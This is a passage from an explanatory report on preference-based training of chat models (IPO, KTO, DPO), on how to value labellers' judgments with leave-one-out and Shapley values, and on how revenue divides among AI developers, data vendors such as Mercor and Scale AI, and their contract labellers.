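With τ = 0.5, the target is 1, so one label for A should multiply the odds of A by e, or 2.72. The odds were 1 to 4, so A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.40 and stays there. If 69 labellers choose A and 31 choose B, the targets of 1 and −1 average 0.38, and A's probability settles at 0.27. The shift under IPO therefore depends on the size of the majority, and a unanimous vote doesn't push A's odds to infinity.

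The drawback of a fixed target is that it can be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. In the example, the target is 1, and the policy would still give B more often even if every labeller preferred A. The same paper proves that, in general, IPO ranks a pair correctly only if the margin is large enough to overcome the reference model's starting bias. For the tenant's pair, that requires τ below about 0.36.

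IPO doesn't solve the problem of unjudged answers either. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the comparisons cover only some answers, a policy can fit the IPO loss perfectly and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO.

### KTO: learning from one thumb

Most people who judge a chat model's answers see one at a time and press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can train on these single verdicts. The method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

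For each answer, KTO computes

gain = ln(trained probability / reference probability) − KL divergence of the policy from the reference model

and, in its default form, these losses:

- thumbs up: 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain))
- thumbs down: 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(β × gain))

Before training, every gain is zero and every loss is 0.5. Suppose a user gives answer A a thumbs up, β is 0.5, and training moves A's probability from 0.2 to 0.3. The log-ratio is 0.41, the KL divergence is 0.03, the gain is 0.38, and the loss falls to 0.45. If another user gave B a thumbs down, the same change would lower that loss to 0.48, and each loss can be computed without the other user's verdict.

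Subtracting the KL divergence prevents a policy from improving its loss just by drifting far from the reference model. Measuring the divergence exactly would require slow sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing answers in a batch with the wrong prompts.

KTO also treats surprising labels differently. DPO gives the greatest weight to choices that are very unlikely under the policy. In KTO, the update shrinks to zero when the gain is extreme in either direction, so training mostly ignores labels that strongly contradict the policy. This protects against careless clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that it may also ignore data that are hard to learn but correct. A label from a lone user who knew the law on deposits could be ignored for this reason.

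A theorem in the paper shows how DPO can favour the minority. If a share *p* of labellers prefers A, the best DPO policy still gives B more often whenever

*p*^(1/β) × reference probability of A < (1 − *p*)^(1/β) × reference probability of B

For the tenant's pair, with 69% for A, this happens at any β above about 0.58. The majority has moved the policy toward A, but not far enough to overcome the higher probability the reference model gives B. A KTO update, by contrast, always raises A relative to B when the developer weights good and bad labels equally, though this doesn't guarantee that A ends up more likely than B.

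To train KTO on the same data as DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good answer and one bad one, which they call a naive assumption. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and without prior supervised fine-tuning it was clearly better on Llama models of 7 and 30 billion. They found no significant difference between the two methods on the Pythia models. On a set of school maths problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. KTO also kept up with DPO on a Llama model when the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the remaining good ones more weight.

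To test whether KTO still benefited from paired answers, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting Mistral model beat its target answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points each way, so KTO appears to have done about as well with far less data.

These tests don't show how hard real thumbs ratings are to interpret, because their labels came from people comparing two answers to the same question. A user's thumbs down may mean that the answer was bad, that the question was hopeless, or that the answer was correct but unwelcome, such as that the landlord can keep the deposit. Comparing answers to the same question cancels out its difficulty, which a single rating can't do. KTO has nonetheless spread to newer kinds of model. *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make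 reasoning models more factual, uses KTO because it accepts single labels and copes with unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

### What a stored comparison can do

Developers could reuse comparisons before DPO by training a new reward model on an old dataset. But using that reward model to improve a chat model meant running reinforcement learning, which is costly and easy to get wrong. With DPO, anyone who has the dataset and can fine-tune a language model can train directly on the comparisons.

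In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues hired nobody to produce training data. A classifier made the film-review pairs. The summary comparisons were ones that Stiennon and colleagues had collected three years earlier on a different model's output. The dialogue comparisons came from Anthropic's project, mostly from its core group of about 20 workers. In 2024, Xu and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's comparisons, as did Ethayarajh and colleagues, who mixed them with two other public collections. Choices that a few people made for one company's assistant have therefore shaped a series of other researchers' models, at values of β that those researchers picked.

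Comparisons lose value as models change, because the stored answers no longer match what the current model would write. Lambert cites research suggesting that answers from the model in training work better than the popular public datasets, which pool the output of many models. The safety experiment also suggests this.

The other limit is access to the data. Lambert reports that data vendors' standard contracts often forbid the buyer to release it. The largest human preference datasets published recently for training models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, and most commercial data stay with the companies that paid for them. Those companies can reuse their comparisons on the next model at no further labelling cost, while the labellers usually have no copy.

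## What one human judgment is worth

A company can train on a stored comparison many times, so the fee it paid doesn't determine what the comparison is worth. "Worth" can mean the price paid, the average contribution (the whole improvement divided by the number of contributors), the marginal value (how much worse the model would be without one particular contribution, with all others kept), or the replacement cost (the expense of getting equally useful judgments some other way). These can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same judgment.

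### A toy dataset

Suppose a developer pays 100 labellers $25 each to judge ten pairs of answers. With *n* labellers, the chat model gains 30 × *n*/(*n* + 10) points on a quality test, and each point brings in $1,000. The curve is made up, but it has diminishing returns, as real ones do. The first labeller adds 2.7 points, the first ten together add 15, and all 100 add 27.3.

| Meaning of worth | How to work it out | Per labeller |
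|---|---|---|
| Price paid | The fee | $25 |
| Average contribution | The whole gain, $27,273, divided by 100 | $273 |
| Marginal value | The gain with 100 labellers minus the gain with 99 | $25 |
| Replacement cost | A new labeller's fee, plus $10 to recruit and brief them | $35 |

If one labeller leaves, the gain falls from 27.27 points to 27.25, a change no real test would detect, but it falls to zero if all of them leave. The 100 marginal values add up to about $2,500, less than a tenth of what the labellers bring in as a group.

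The price matches the marginal value because this developer keeps hiring until the next labeller would cost more than they add. The hundredth labeller adds $25.02 and the 101st would add $24.57, so hiring stops at 100. The price can therefore be low even when the average contribution is high, so one can't be inferred from the other.

The $273 overstates the labellers' contribution because it includes the whole gain. Their judgments would have produced nothing without the reference model, the computers and the engineers.

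In real datasets too, the average comparison is probably worth much more than the marginal one. Aouad and colleagues proposed that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that is right, the average comparison in a set of 300,000 contributes about 25 times as much as the last one. But one person can supply many comparisons. About 20 workers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's early data, or about 4% each, and losing one of them might well have made a measurable difference.

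Replacement cost is the hardest of these to estimate. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, define it as the cost of recreating an equally useful dataset from scratch, and apply it to pre-training text. To keep their estimate low, they assume that people type 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, writing the training text of 64 language models would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Under the same assumptions, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its 15th edition took an investment of $32 million.

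A buyer pays no more than the replacement cost or what the data are worth to it, whichever is lower, so a high replacement cost doesn't mean that anyone would pay it. For three of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, the replacement cost of the text exceeded a year's revenue, and a company in that position would train on less text.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Marginal value has a simple formula. If *V* is the model's score on some test, then

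leave-one-out value of a contributor = *V*(everyone) − *V*(everyone except that contributor)

It runs into trouble when two people know the same thing. Suppose Ines and Tom are both housing advisers, and Ruth has worked on a helpline for worried tenants. Either adviser's choices are enough to teach a reward model to mark down the false claim about double repayment, which adds 6 points to its accuracy. A second adviser adds nothing. Ruth's choices teach the model to recognise a considerate reply, which adds 4 points whoever else takes part. All three together add 10 points.

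Without Ines, Tom still supplies the 6 points, so her leave-one-out value is zero. Tom's is also zero, because Ines supplies the same points without him. Ruth's is 4. The three values add up to 4 although the group added 10 points, and Ines and Tom get no credit for the other 6.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, argue that a fair valuation should meet three conditions:

- A contributor who never changes the score, whichever group they join, gets zero.
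- Two contributors who would add the same to every group get the same.
- If the overall score is the sum of separate scores, a contributor's value is the sum of their values for each.

Only one formula, the *Shapley value*, meets all three, up to a constant that sets the scale. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide winnings among a group of players. If contributors join one at a time, a contributor's Shapley value is how much the score rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

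| Order of arrival | Ines adds | Tom adds | Ruth adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Tom, Ruth | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Ines, Ruth, Tom | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Tom, Ines, Ruth | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Tom, Ruth, Ines | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ruth, Ines, Tom | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Ruth, Tom, Ines | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The values now add up to 10. The same thing as a formula, for *n* contributors, is

Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*) × sum over every group *S* without *i* of [*V*(*S* and *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / (number of groups of that size without *i*)

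Ines adds 6 on her own, 0 to Tom alone, 6 to Ruth alone, and 0 to Tom and Ruth together. Her average contribution is therefore 6 when she joins nobody, 3 when she joins one person, and 0 when she joins two. The mean of those averages is (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3, as in the table.

Ghorbani and Zou stress that the Shapley value of someone's work still depends on the other data, the learning method and the test. If a third housing adviser joins, Ines's value falls from 3 to 2, though her judgments haven't changed. If the developer tests only for legal accuracy, Ruth's value falls to zero.

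In their experiments, the Shapley value was better than leave-one-out at finding bad data. They took three small datasets with some wrong labels and inspected the items in order of value, lowest first. In one, a spam filter's training set, 600 of 3,000 emails were mislabelled. The Shapley ranking found the errors after the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with one of the three models and about as well as random inspection with the other two. A contributor can have a negative value without having done anything wrong. In another test, on medical records from 22 British health centres, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. The researchers suspect that its patients differed from the general population. In most places the people who developed the disease were older than those who did not, but in Nottingham there was no significant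 age difference.

### Why developers can't compute either for a frontier model

Each leave-one-out value requires retraining the model without that contribution. A project with 40 labellers, like InstructGPT's, would need 40 extra training runs, which is expensive but possible for a small model. Valuing every comparison in a set of a million would take a million runs.

Shapley values need far more training runs because they cover every possible group, and forty labellers can form about 1.1 trillion groups. Ghorbani and Zou instead add people in random orders and average each person's contribution across them. In each order, they stop once the score is within the test's margin of error of the full model's, and count everyone remaining as adding nothing. This works for small classifiers, but each addition still requires a training run. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) developed faster approximations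 in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, with sharing profits among contributors as one possible use. Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly by their Shapley values, and they note that the measure leaves out things such as privacy.

More computing power wouldn't solve the remaining problems. Two training runs on identical data can differ by more than one labeller's contribution, so noise can hide that contribution. There is also no agreed *V* for a chat model. A spam filter is right or wrong about an email, but a chat model's score depends on who judges it and how they weigh accuracy against warmth. In recent recipes, a comparison may also pass through a reward model and then a specialist model before it reaches the product, so a developer would have to repeat all of those stages to measure its effect.

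### What 1.4 million comparisons bought

Without a value for each comparison, the closest substitute is how much a model improves as its developer adds comparisons in bulk. The best-documented commercial case, though old, is *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the chat model of the same name. It describes 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had published the year before. Labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, picked one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better.

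The data arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta took on more labellers and they became faster with practice. Nearly half of the total came in the last three weeks. Meta retrained reward models of several sizes as the data accumulated. Accuracy rose with more data and with larger models, and it had not levelled off when collection ended, which Meta took as a sign that more labelling would have helped further.

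Training on this very large collection produced only modest accuracy. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the labellers on 63.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4, which had learned from human feedback but had no special training for this task.

The reward model's accuracy varied widely around this average. When labellers had marked one answer as significantly better, the reward model picked the same one 80.7% of the time. When they had marked the difference as negligible, it agreed with them 54.7% of the time, not much above chance. Such pairs became much more common as the project went on, because the chat model was improving and both answers were often good. Later comparisons therefore added less individually, since they joined a larger dataset and recorded weaker preferences. They were still necessary to keep the reward model accurate on the newer chat model's answers.

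A more accurate reward model doesn't always seem to produce a better chat model. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, some of the most accurate reward models helped little in reinforcement learning. Meta had earlier reasoned that, everything else being equal, improving a reward model's accuracy directly improves the chat model.

### What vendors charge

Meta did not say what it paid for the comparisons. A post from Lambert's newsletter, reproduced on the site Personal Learnings, estimates $6–10 million, or $4.20 to $7.10 each, based on the price per comparison in publicly known contracts. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, uses a much lower range of $0.30 to $0.67. Its low end is for simple choices by people without special expertise, whereas Meta's labellers wrote the prompts and held conversations of about four turns. Both ranges are outsiders' estimates of what the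 buyer pays, which is more than the labeller receives.

Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. At the estimated Llama 2 price, that would buy roughly 70,000 to 120,000 comparisons. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks to settle the instructions, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. In his 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that buyers throw out "much of the first batches" but doesn't give a share. If all six batches were the same size and a buyer discarded half of each of the first two, it would lose a sixth of the data and pay a fifth more for each comparison it kept.

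Poor labelling is only one cause of waste. Lambert warns that data which don't fit a team's existing training system go stale while engineers adapt the system. A team new to the work may reach the last weeks with no gain on its tests and still have to collect comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model, and calls this a cost of doing business. The labellers did the same work whether or not the buyer could use it.

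Prices also reflect the state of the market. According to Lambert, vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer and give priority to buyers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers of judgments in mathematics and coding have to book weeks ahead. Zhang and Duan (2024), in *VickreyFeedback*, write that nobody had considered the economic utility of a preference dataset, and propose to buy the data by auction. They report that this is a cost-effective way to concentrate spending on high-quality feedback. The title refers to the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid and so has no reason to bid more or less than the item is worth to them. Such an auction could bring prices closer to marginal value, but not to the average contribution.

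### Quantity against quality

More comparisons can make a better reward model, as Llama 2 suggested, but newer evidence shows that this depends heavily on which comparisons are added. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, tested this on an early version of their collection, which had 16 million pairs. When they added 12 million unchecked pairs from public sources, the reward model did no better than one trained only on their small starting set. When they filtered the pairs first, it kept improving as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 1.8% of the full training set, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

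Many of the pairs that failed the checks had their labels reversed, and Liu and colleagues got a further improvement by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. A pair that would have harmed the model became useful once somebody knew it was wrong, so part of a comparison's apparent value is due to whoever checked it.

A separate experiment measured how much working conditions matter. The same labellers judged three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set, starting from a model that averaged 71.0 across their tests.

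| What the labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a note on the type of task, the qualities to look for and how to decide | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and chat models for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people's judgments produced eight times the gain when they had better tools and instructions. For the tenant's pair, that would mean looking up whether landlords must pay back double instead of guessing. Checking takes longer, and the experiment doesn't show how much more it cost, so the gain per dollar could be much less than eightfold.

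Liu and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that more data improves learning when a preference has an objective basis, but not when it is a matter of taste. If that holds generally, it would be worth buying more labels on whether answer B is false than on whether its tone is kind.

### Whether machines can replace the judges

If a language model can make an equally useful comparison for a few cents, the cost of replacing a human comparison falls to the same amount, however much human judgments contributed in the past. *The Economics of Alignment* estimates that AI feedback costs about one-eleventh as much as human feedback.

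Models first replaced human labellers at writing answers. During the Llama 2 project, Meta's researchers compared 180 labeller-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often competitive, so they suggested moving effort from writing to judging. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that machine-written answers have since "largely won" in supervised fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

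Judging took longer to automate, and the early attempts still used people for part of the work. For Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people wrote a list of principles. A model revised its own answers to fit them, and a model also used them to pick the less harmful of two answers. The reward model was trained on these judgments about harm and on human judgments about helpfulness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee and colleagues later had an off-the-shelf language model supply the reward during reinforcement learning, and the survey cites their work as evidence that such models agree closely with people.

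UltraFeedback replaced human comparisons with ratings from a language model. It collected answers to a large set of prompts from a pool of language models, had a language model rate them, and paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a lower-rated one. Lambert calls it the first prominent machine-made preference dataset and credits it with starting the rapid spread of DPO. Zephyr, a small chat model that was part of that spread, learned its preferences from UltraFeedback with no new human comparisons.

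Lambert's verdict on preference data is "more mixed" than his verdict on written answers. Academic studies find that AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback, yet the leading companies still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Outsiders can't tell whether the studies fail to measure a benefit that the companies see or the companies are protecting data that has lost value. Spending on human data in general remains high. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that high-quality human data for the later stages of training cost more than the computing. But that estimate includes expert work on problems with checkable answers, so it doesn't show that comparisons like the tenant's are still expensive.

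The publisher Manning offers a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but have little bias, while machine preferences have little noise but more bias. Careless clicks by 100 labellers mostly cancel out, but a model that favours warm, confident prose will probably choose the tenant's answer B every time, so asking it 100 times only repeats the mistake. The rule somewhat understates human bias, since the human inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found don't cancel out either.

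The Skywork experiments tested the substitution directly. Liu and colleagues filtered a random sample of unchecked public pairs in different ways and added each filtered version to their starting data. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The researchers acknowledge that their model judges may have been too weak.

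Other results in the same paper show that the weakness depends on the subject. On a test of difficult pairs, the chat model GPT-4o picked the better answer 59.8% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scored 86.2% and got every coding pair right. It scored only 67.5% on knowledge questions, where the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 76.6%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each matched real human preferences about 67% of the time, compared with 77% for the Skywork model. AI feedback therefore fell short mainly in predicting what people would like and in judging what is true in fields without automatic checks. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the gaps may have narrowed.

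Even a perfect machine judge would depend on human judgment. A chat model used as a judge has usually learned partly from earlier labellers' choices. Adding human-labelled examples to the Skywork judges' prompts also improved the resulting reward model by 0.9 points.

If a developer trains a judge on Ines's choices and uses it in place of Tom, Tom's marginal value is zero and replacing him costs a few cents. If the developer also removes Ines's choices, the judge may no longer be able to pick the better answer. It is uncertain how much worse the judge would get, because a language model also learns about tenancy law and good manners from its pre-training text. To find out, a developer would have to train the same judge with and without human comparisons. The 0.9 points measure only the effect of the examples in the judges' prompts, not the effect of the human choices that had already shaped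 the judges.

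## How the money divides between developers, vendors and labellers

*Value capture* means who ends up with the money or other benefit that people's judgments help to create. The money mostly travels down a short chain. Customers pay an AI developer, the developer pays a data vendor, and the vendor pays the labellers. Vendors don't publish full accounts, so outsiders piece the chain together from leaked documents, announcements and estimates, which mix four different amounts:

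- *Gross revenue* is everything a vendor bills its customers, including the part it passes on to labellers.
- *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, mostly labellers' pay.
- *Profit* is what remains after all the other costs, such as office staff, software and lawyers.
- *Valuation* is what the whole company would be worth at the price investors last paid for its shares. It reflects the profits they expect in future.

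Suppose a vendor bills $100, pays labellers $67 and spends $25 on everything else. Its gross revenue is $100, its gross margin is 33% and its profit is $8. Investors who expect it to grow quickly might still value it at $700.

### Where a dollar paid to Mercor goes

Mercor's finances have leaked in more detail than any other vendor's. It began in 2023 as a recruitment service, and now sells AI developers the work of doctors, lawyers, writers and other professionals. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives Mercor's gross revenue as $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat products. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

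Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the same article, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts the contractors' share at 60–70%. All of these are the company's own figures or journalists' accounts of them, and no published audit backs them.

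*The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. In June, Mercor's *run rate*, one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $2 billion, or about $5.5 million a day. On this rough estimate, contractors received at least 73% of revenue. That is slightly above the reported range, perhaps because the figures are rounded and come from different weeks.

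The table shows how one dollar that a developer paid Mercor in the second quarter was divided. The first two rows use the reported margin, and the rest are guesses. The guesses assume that Mercor's 400 or so full-time staff earn $250,000 on average. They also rely on a statement by its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries.

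| Part of the dollar | Cents |
|---|---|
| Contractors' pay and other direct costs | 67 |
| Gross margin | 33 |
| Staff salaries, out of the margin (guess) | 5 |
| Running AI models, out of the margin (guess) | 15 |
| Everything else, including profit (guess) | 13 |

If part of the inference bill already counts as a direct cost, more than 13 cents would remain. Outlook Business reports that Mercor has been profitable since its launch, but does not give the size of the profit.

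A vendor's margin limits how far it could raise pay on its own. If Mercor passed on all 33 cents it keeps from each dollar of revenue, a rate of $45 an hour would rise to about $67, but Mercor would have no money left to find customers or check the work.

### Selling the same data more than once

According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Direct costs would take 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, down from 73 in 2025. A vendor can also raise its margin by selling the same data to several customers, so contractors' hourly pay wouldn't have to fall.

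Micro1, a smaller competitor, does this with some of its data, and Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts the gross margin on such ready-made products at 80–90%. Suppose a vendor pays labellers $100,000 to build a dataset and sells it to one developer for $150,000, so the labellers receive 67% of the revenue. If the vendor sells copies to four more developers at the same price, its revenue rises to $750,000 and the labellers' share falls to 13%, although their pay is the same. The vendor can do this only if its contracts with the buyers let it resell the data.

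Mercor also plans to depend less on its current customers. It expects makers of foundation models to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from AI start-ups and large companies outside the field. Mercor gave these forecasts to people it wanted money from, so they are probably optimistic.

### What the valuation adds

Foody announced on 10 November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. That valuation is the price per share the investors paid, multiplied by the number of all Mercor's shares. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* notes that the company was valued at about half as much in October 2025. The new round also let employees sell some of their shares, but contractors would not normally have any.

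In a post on X that day, Foody claimed a run rate of $3 billion, based on $250 million of gross sales in the latest month. That puts the valuation at about seven times annualized revenue. If Mercor's gross margin is still 33%, the valuation is about twenty times its annualized gross profit. Investors would pay that only if they expected sales or margins to grow considerably.

NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports Forbes's estimate that Mercor's three founders each own 21% of it. Each stake was worth about $2.2 billion in October 2025 and $4.2 billion after the new funding round. Their combined gain on paper, $6 billion, is about four times what Mercor pays its contractors in a year at $4 million a day. Unlike the contractors' pay, the founders' gain depends on profits that Mercor has yet to make. Large customers can also leave suddenly.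 Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

### Scale AI and Surge AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which implies a valuation of about $29 billion. The shares carry no votes, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Exame's *Como Alexandr Wang se tornou bilionário e peça-chave para ascensão da Meta* (2026) puts his fortune at $3.2 billion, up from $2 billion the year before.

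Developers give vendors unreleased model answers and details of their plans, so Scale's other customers had reason to worry about a rival owning half of the company. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, and OpenAI began winding down its work with Scale.

Estimates of Scale's revenue are hard to reconcile. Outlook Business gives about $870 million for 2024 and a projection of $2 billion for 2025. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reports that 2025 was Scale's best year, with a run rate of a billion dollars. A growing company's run rate is normally higher than its revenue for the year, so the $870 million and $1.5 billion figures can both be right. Heath's figure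 fits with them only if sales fell after the Meta deal or the sources define revenue differently. Scale has since moved towards selling AI systems to businesses, and Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) treats its choice of chief executive as a sign of that shift. Scale's revenue is therefore becoming a poorer guide to spending on labellers.

Even less is known about Surge AI, another large vendor. Forbes estimates its value at about $24 billion. aitrainer.work, a site that lists AI training jobs, gives a run rate of $1.4 billion and pay of $18–24 an hour. No company document supports either of the site's figures.

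| Vendor | Reported revenue | Valuation | Main weakness of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026; run rate of $2 billion in June and $3 billion in November | $20 billion (November 2026) | Company documents and the chief executive's own claims |
| Scale AI | About $870 million in 2024; run rate of $1 billion in 2025 | $29 billion (June 2025) | Estimates that conflict |
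| Surge AI | Run rate of $1.4 billion | About $24 billion | Unconfirmed revenue, and a valuation with no share sale behind it |
| Handshake | Run rate above $1 billion in 2026 | Not reported | Press reports only |
| Micro1 | Run rate of $500 million, of which it keeps $150–200 million | $500 million (September 2025) | One unnamed source for revenue, and an old valuation |

A vendor can reach a high valuation with little revenue. Investors valued one Chinese vendor at $1 billion, about 33 times its $30 million of orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Mercor's valuation is about seven times its run rate.

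### The developers' share, and the users'

The developers' revenue is much larger. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single source for its end-of-July figure. Neither figure is audited, and both are run rates, which can mislead when a company grows fast.

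With Mercor's June figure, the five vendors' run rates add up to about $6 billion, a little over 4% of the two developers' combined $135 billion. So of every dollar that customers pay OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps 4 cents go to data vendors, who pass on just under 3 cents to the people who do the work.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The vendors also sell to Google, Meta and the US Department of Defense, so their revenue overstates what OpenAI and Anthropic pay them. But the estimate leaves out other vendors, such as Turing and Labelbox, and anyone the developers hire directly. Even if the true figure were twice as high, contractors would receive most of what a vendor bills and only a small part of what a developer earns, so the vendor's cut explains little of the gap between a labeller's pay and a developer's revenue.

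Most of the remaining 96 cents isn't profit either. Developers pay for researchers and other staff, and for the computers that train and run the models. Several of the largest have lost money while their revenue grew. Their owners gain when their shares rise in value, as Mercor's founders did, but that gain could disappear if the companies never make a profit.

Users also benefit, but company accounts don't record that benefit. Suppose the tenant gets answer A from a free chat model and recovers an $800 deposit. The developer spends a little on computing, and the labeller who preferred A to B received a fee months earlier. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what they pay for it *consumer surplus*. If the surplus from chat models is large, users may capture more of the value than developers, vendors and labellers together. Revenue figures can't show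 whether they do, because they include only what people paid.

### What the contractors are paid to do

Vendor revenue overstates spending on comparisons, because much of the work is now writing tasks and scoring rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a Mercor contractor called Katya, a former journalist who had lost marketing work to AI. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours. On her second project, she scored real conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions, which is closer to the judgments that train a reward model.

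Other accounts describe a similar mixture of writing and rating. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a team of 40 contractors that includes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa. The team writes social-work tasks about fictional cases for a model to carry out, and another team reviews the model's answers. A video editor in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* writes captions for clips and rates AI-generated videos.

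People still compare answers for money. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India who spent about five hours a day for three days on a task that involved comparing two answers. The worker found the task on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. But vendors don't publish how much of their revenue comes from comparisons, so developers' total spending on comparisons is unknown.

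### Advertised pay and actual earnings

The rates platforms advertise vary widely by profession and country. Infobae reports Outlier's rates, citing an essay by Yale University researcher Julián Posada in the news site Rest of World. Mint reports Mercor's rates.

| Work | Platform | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | Mercor | Up to $250 |
| Doctor in the United States | Outlier | Up to $180 |
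| Poet | Mercor | Up to $150 |
| Video editor | Mercor | Up to $45 |
| Swahili speaker in Tanzania | Outlier | Up to $12.50 |
| Tagalog speaker in the Philippines | Outlier | Up to $7.50 |

The doctor's rate is 24 times the Tagalog speaker's, and the gap reflects both profession and country. The doctors assess medical answers and the Tagalog speakers do language tasks, so Cook overstates the similarity in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* by calling this pay for the same work. Measuring the effect of country alone would require comparing pay for the same task in two places.

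These rates are maximums, and they apply only to hours the platform pays for. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platforms and were paid for 14.8 of them, so about 35% of their time was unpaid. At that proportion, a Tagalog speaker on $7.50 an hour would earn $4.89 for each hour worked. The study predates most of the current expert work, so the proportion may differ for doctors and lawyers.

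Workers on expert platforms also report unpaid time, though the evidence comes from individual accounts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who billed 20 hours a week until her project tripled its workforce. She then billed three hours in two weeks and spent much of her time refreshing the screen for new tasks. The client had also shortened the time allowed for each task, and she received nothing for tasks that ran over. Mindrift, another platform, pays for each correct task, not by the hour. The Pulitzer Center reports that some Mindrift workers wait weeks or months for a first task. Workers have gone to court over several of these practices.

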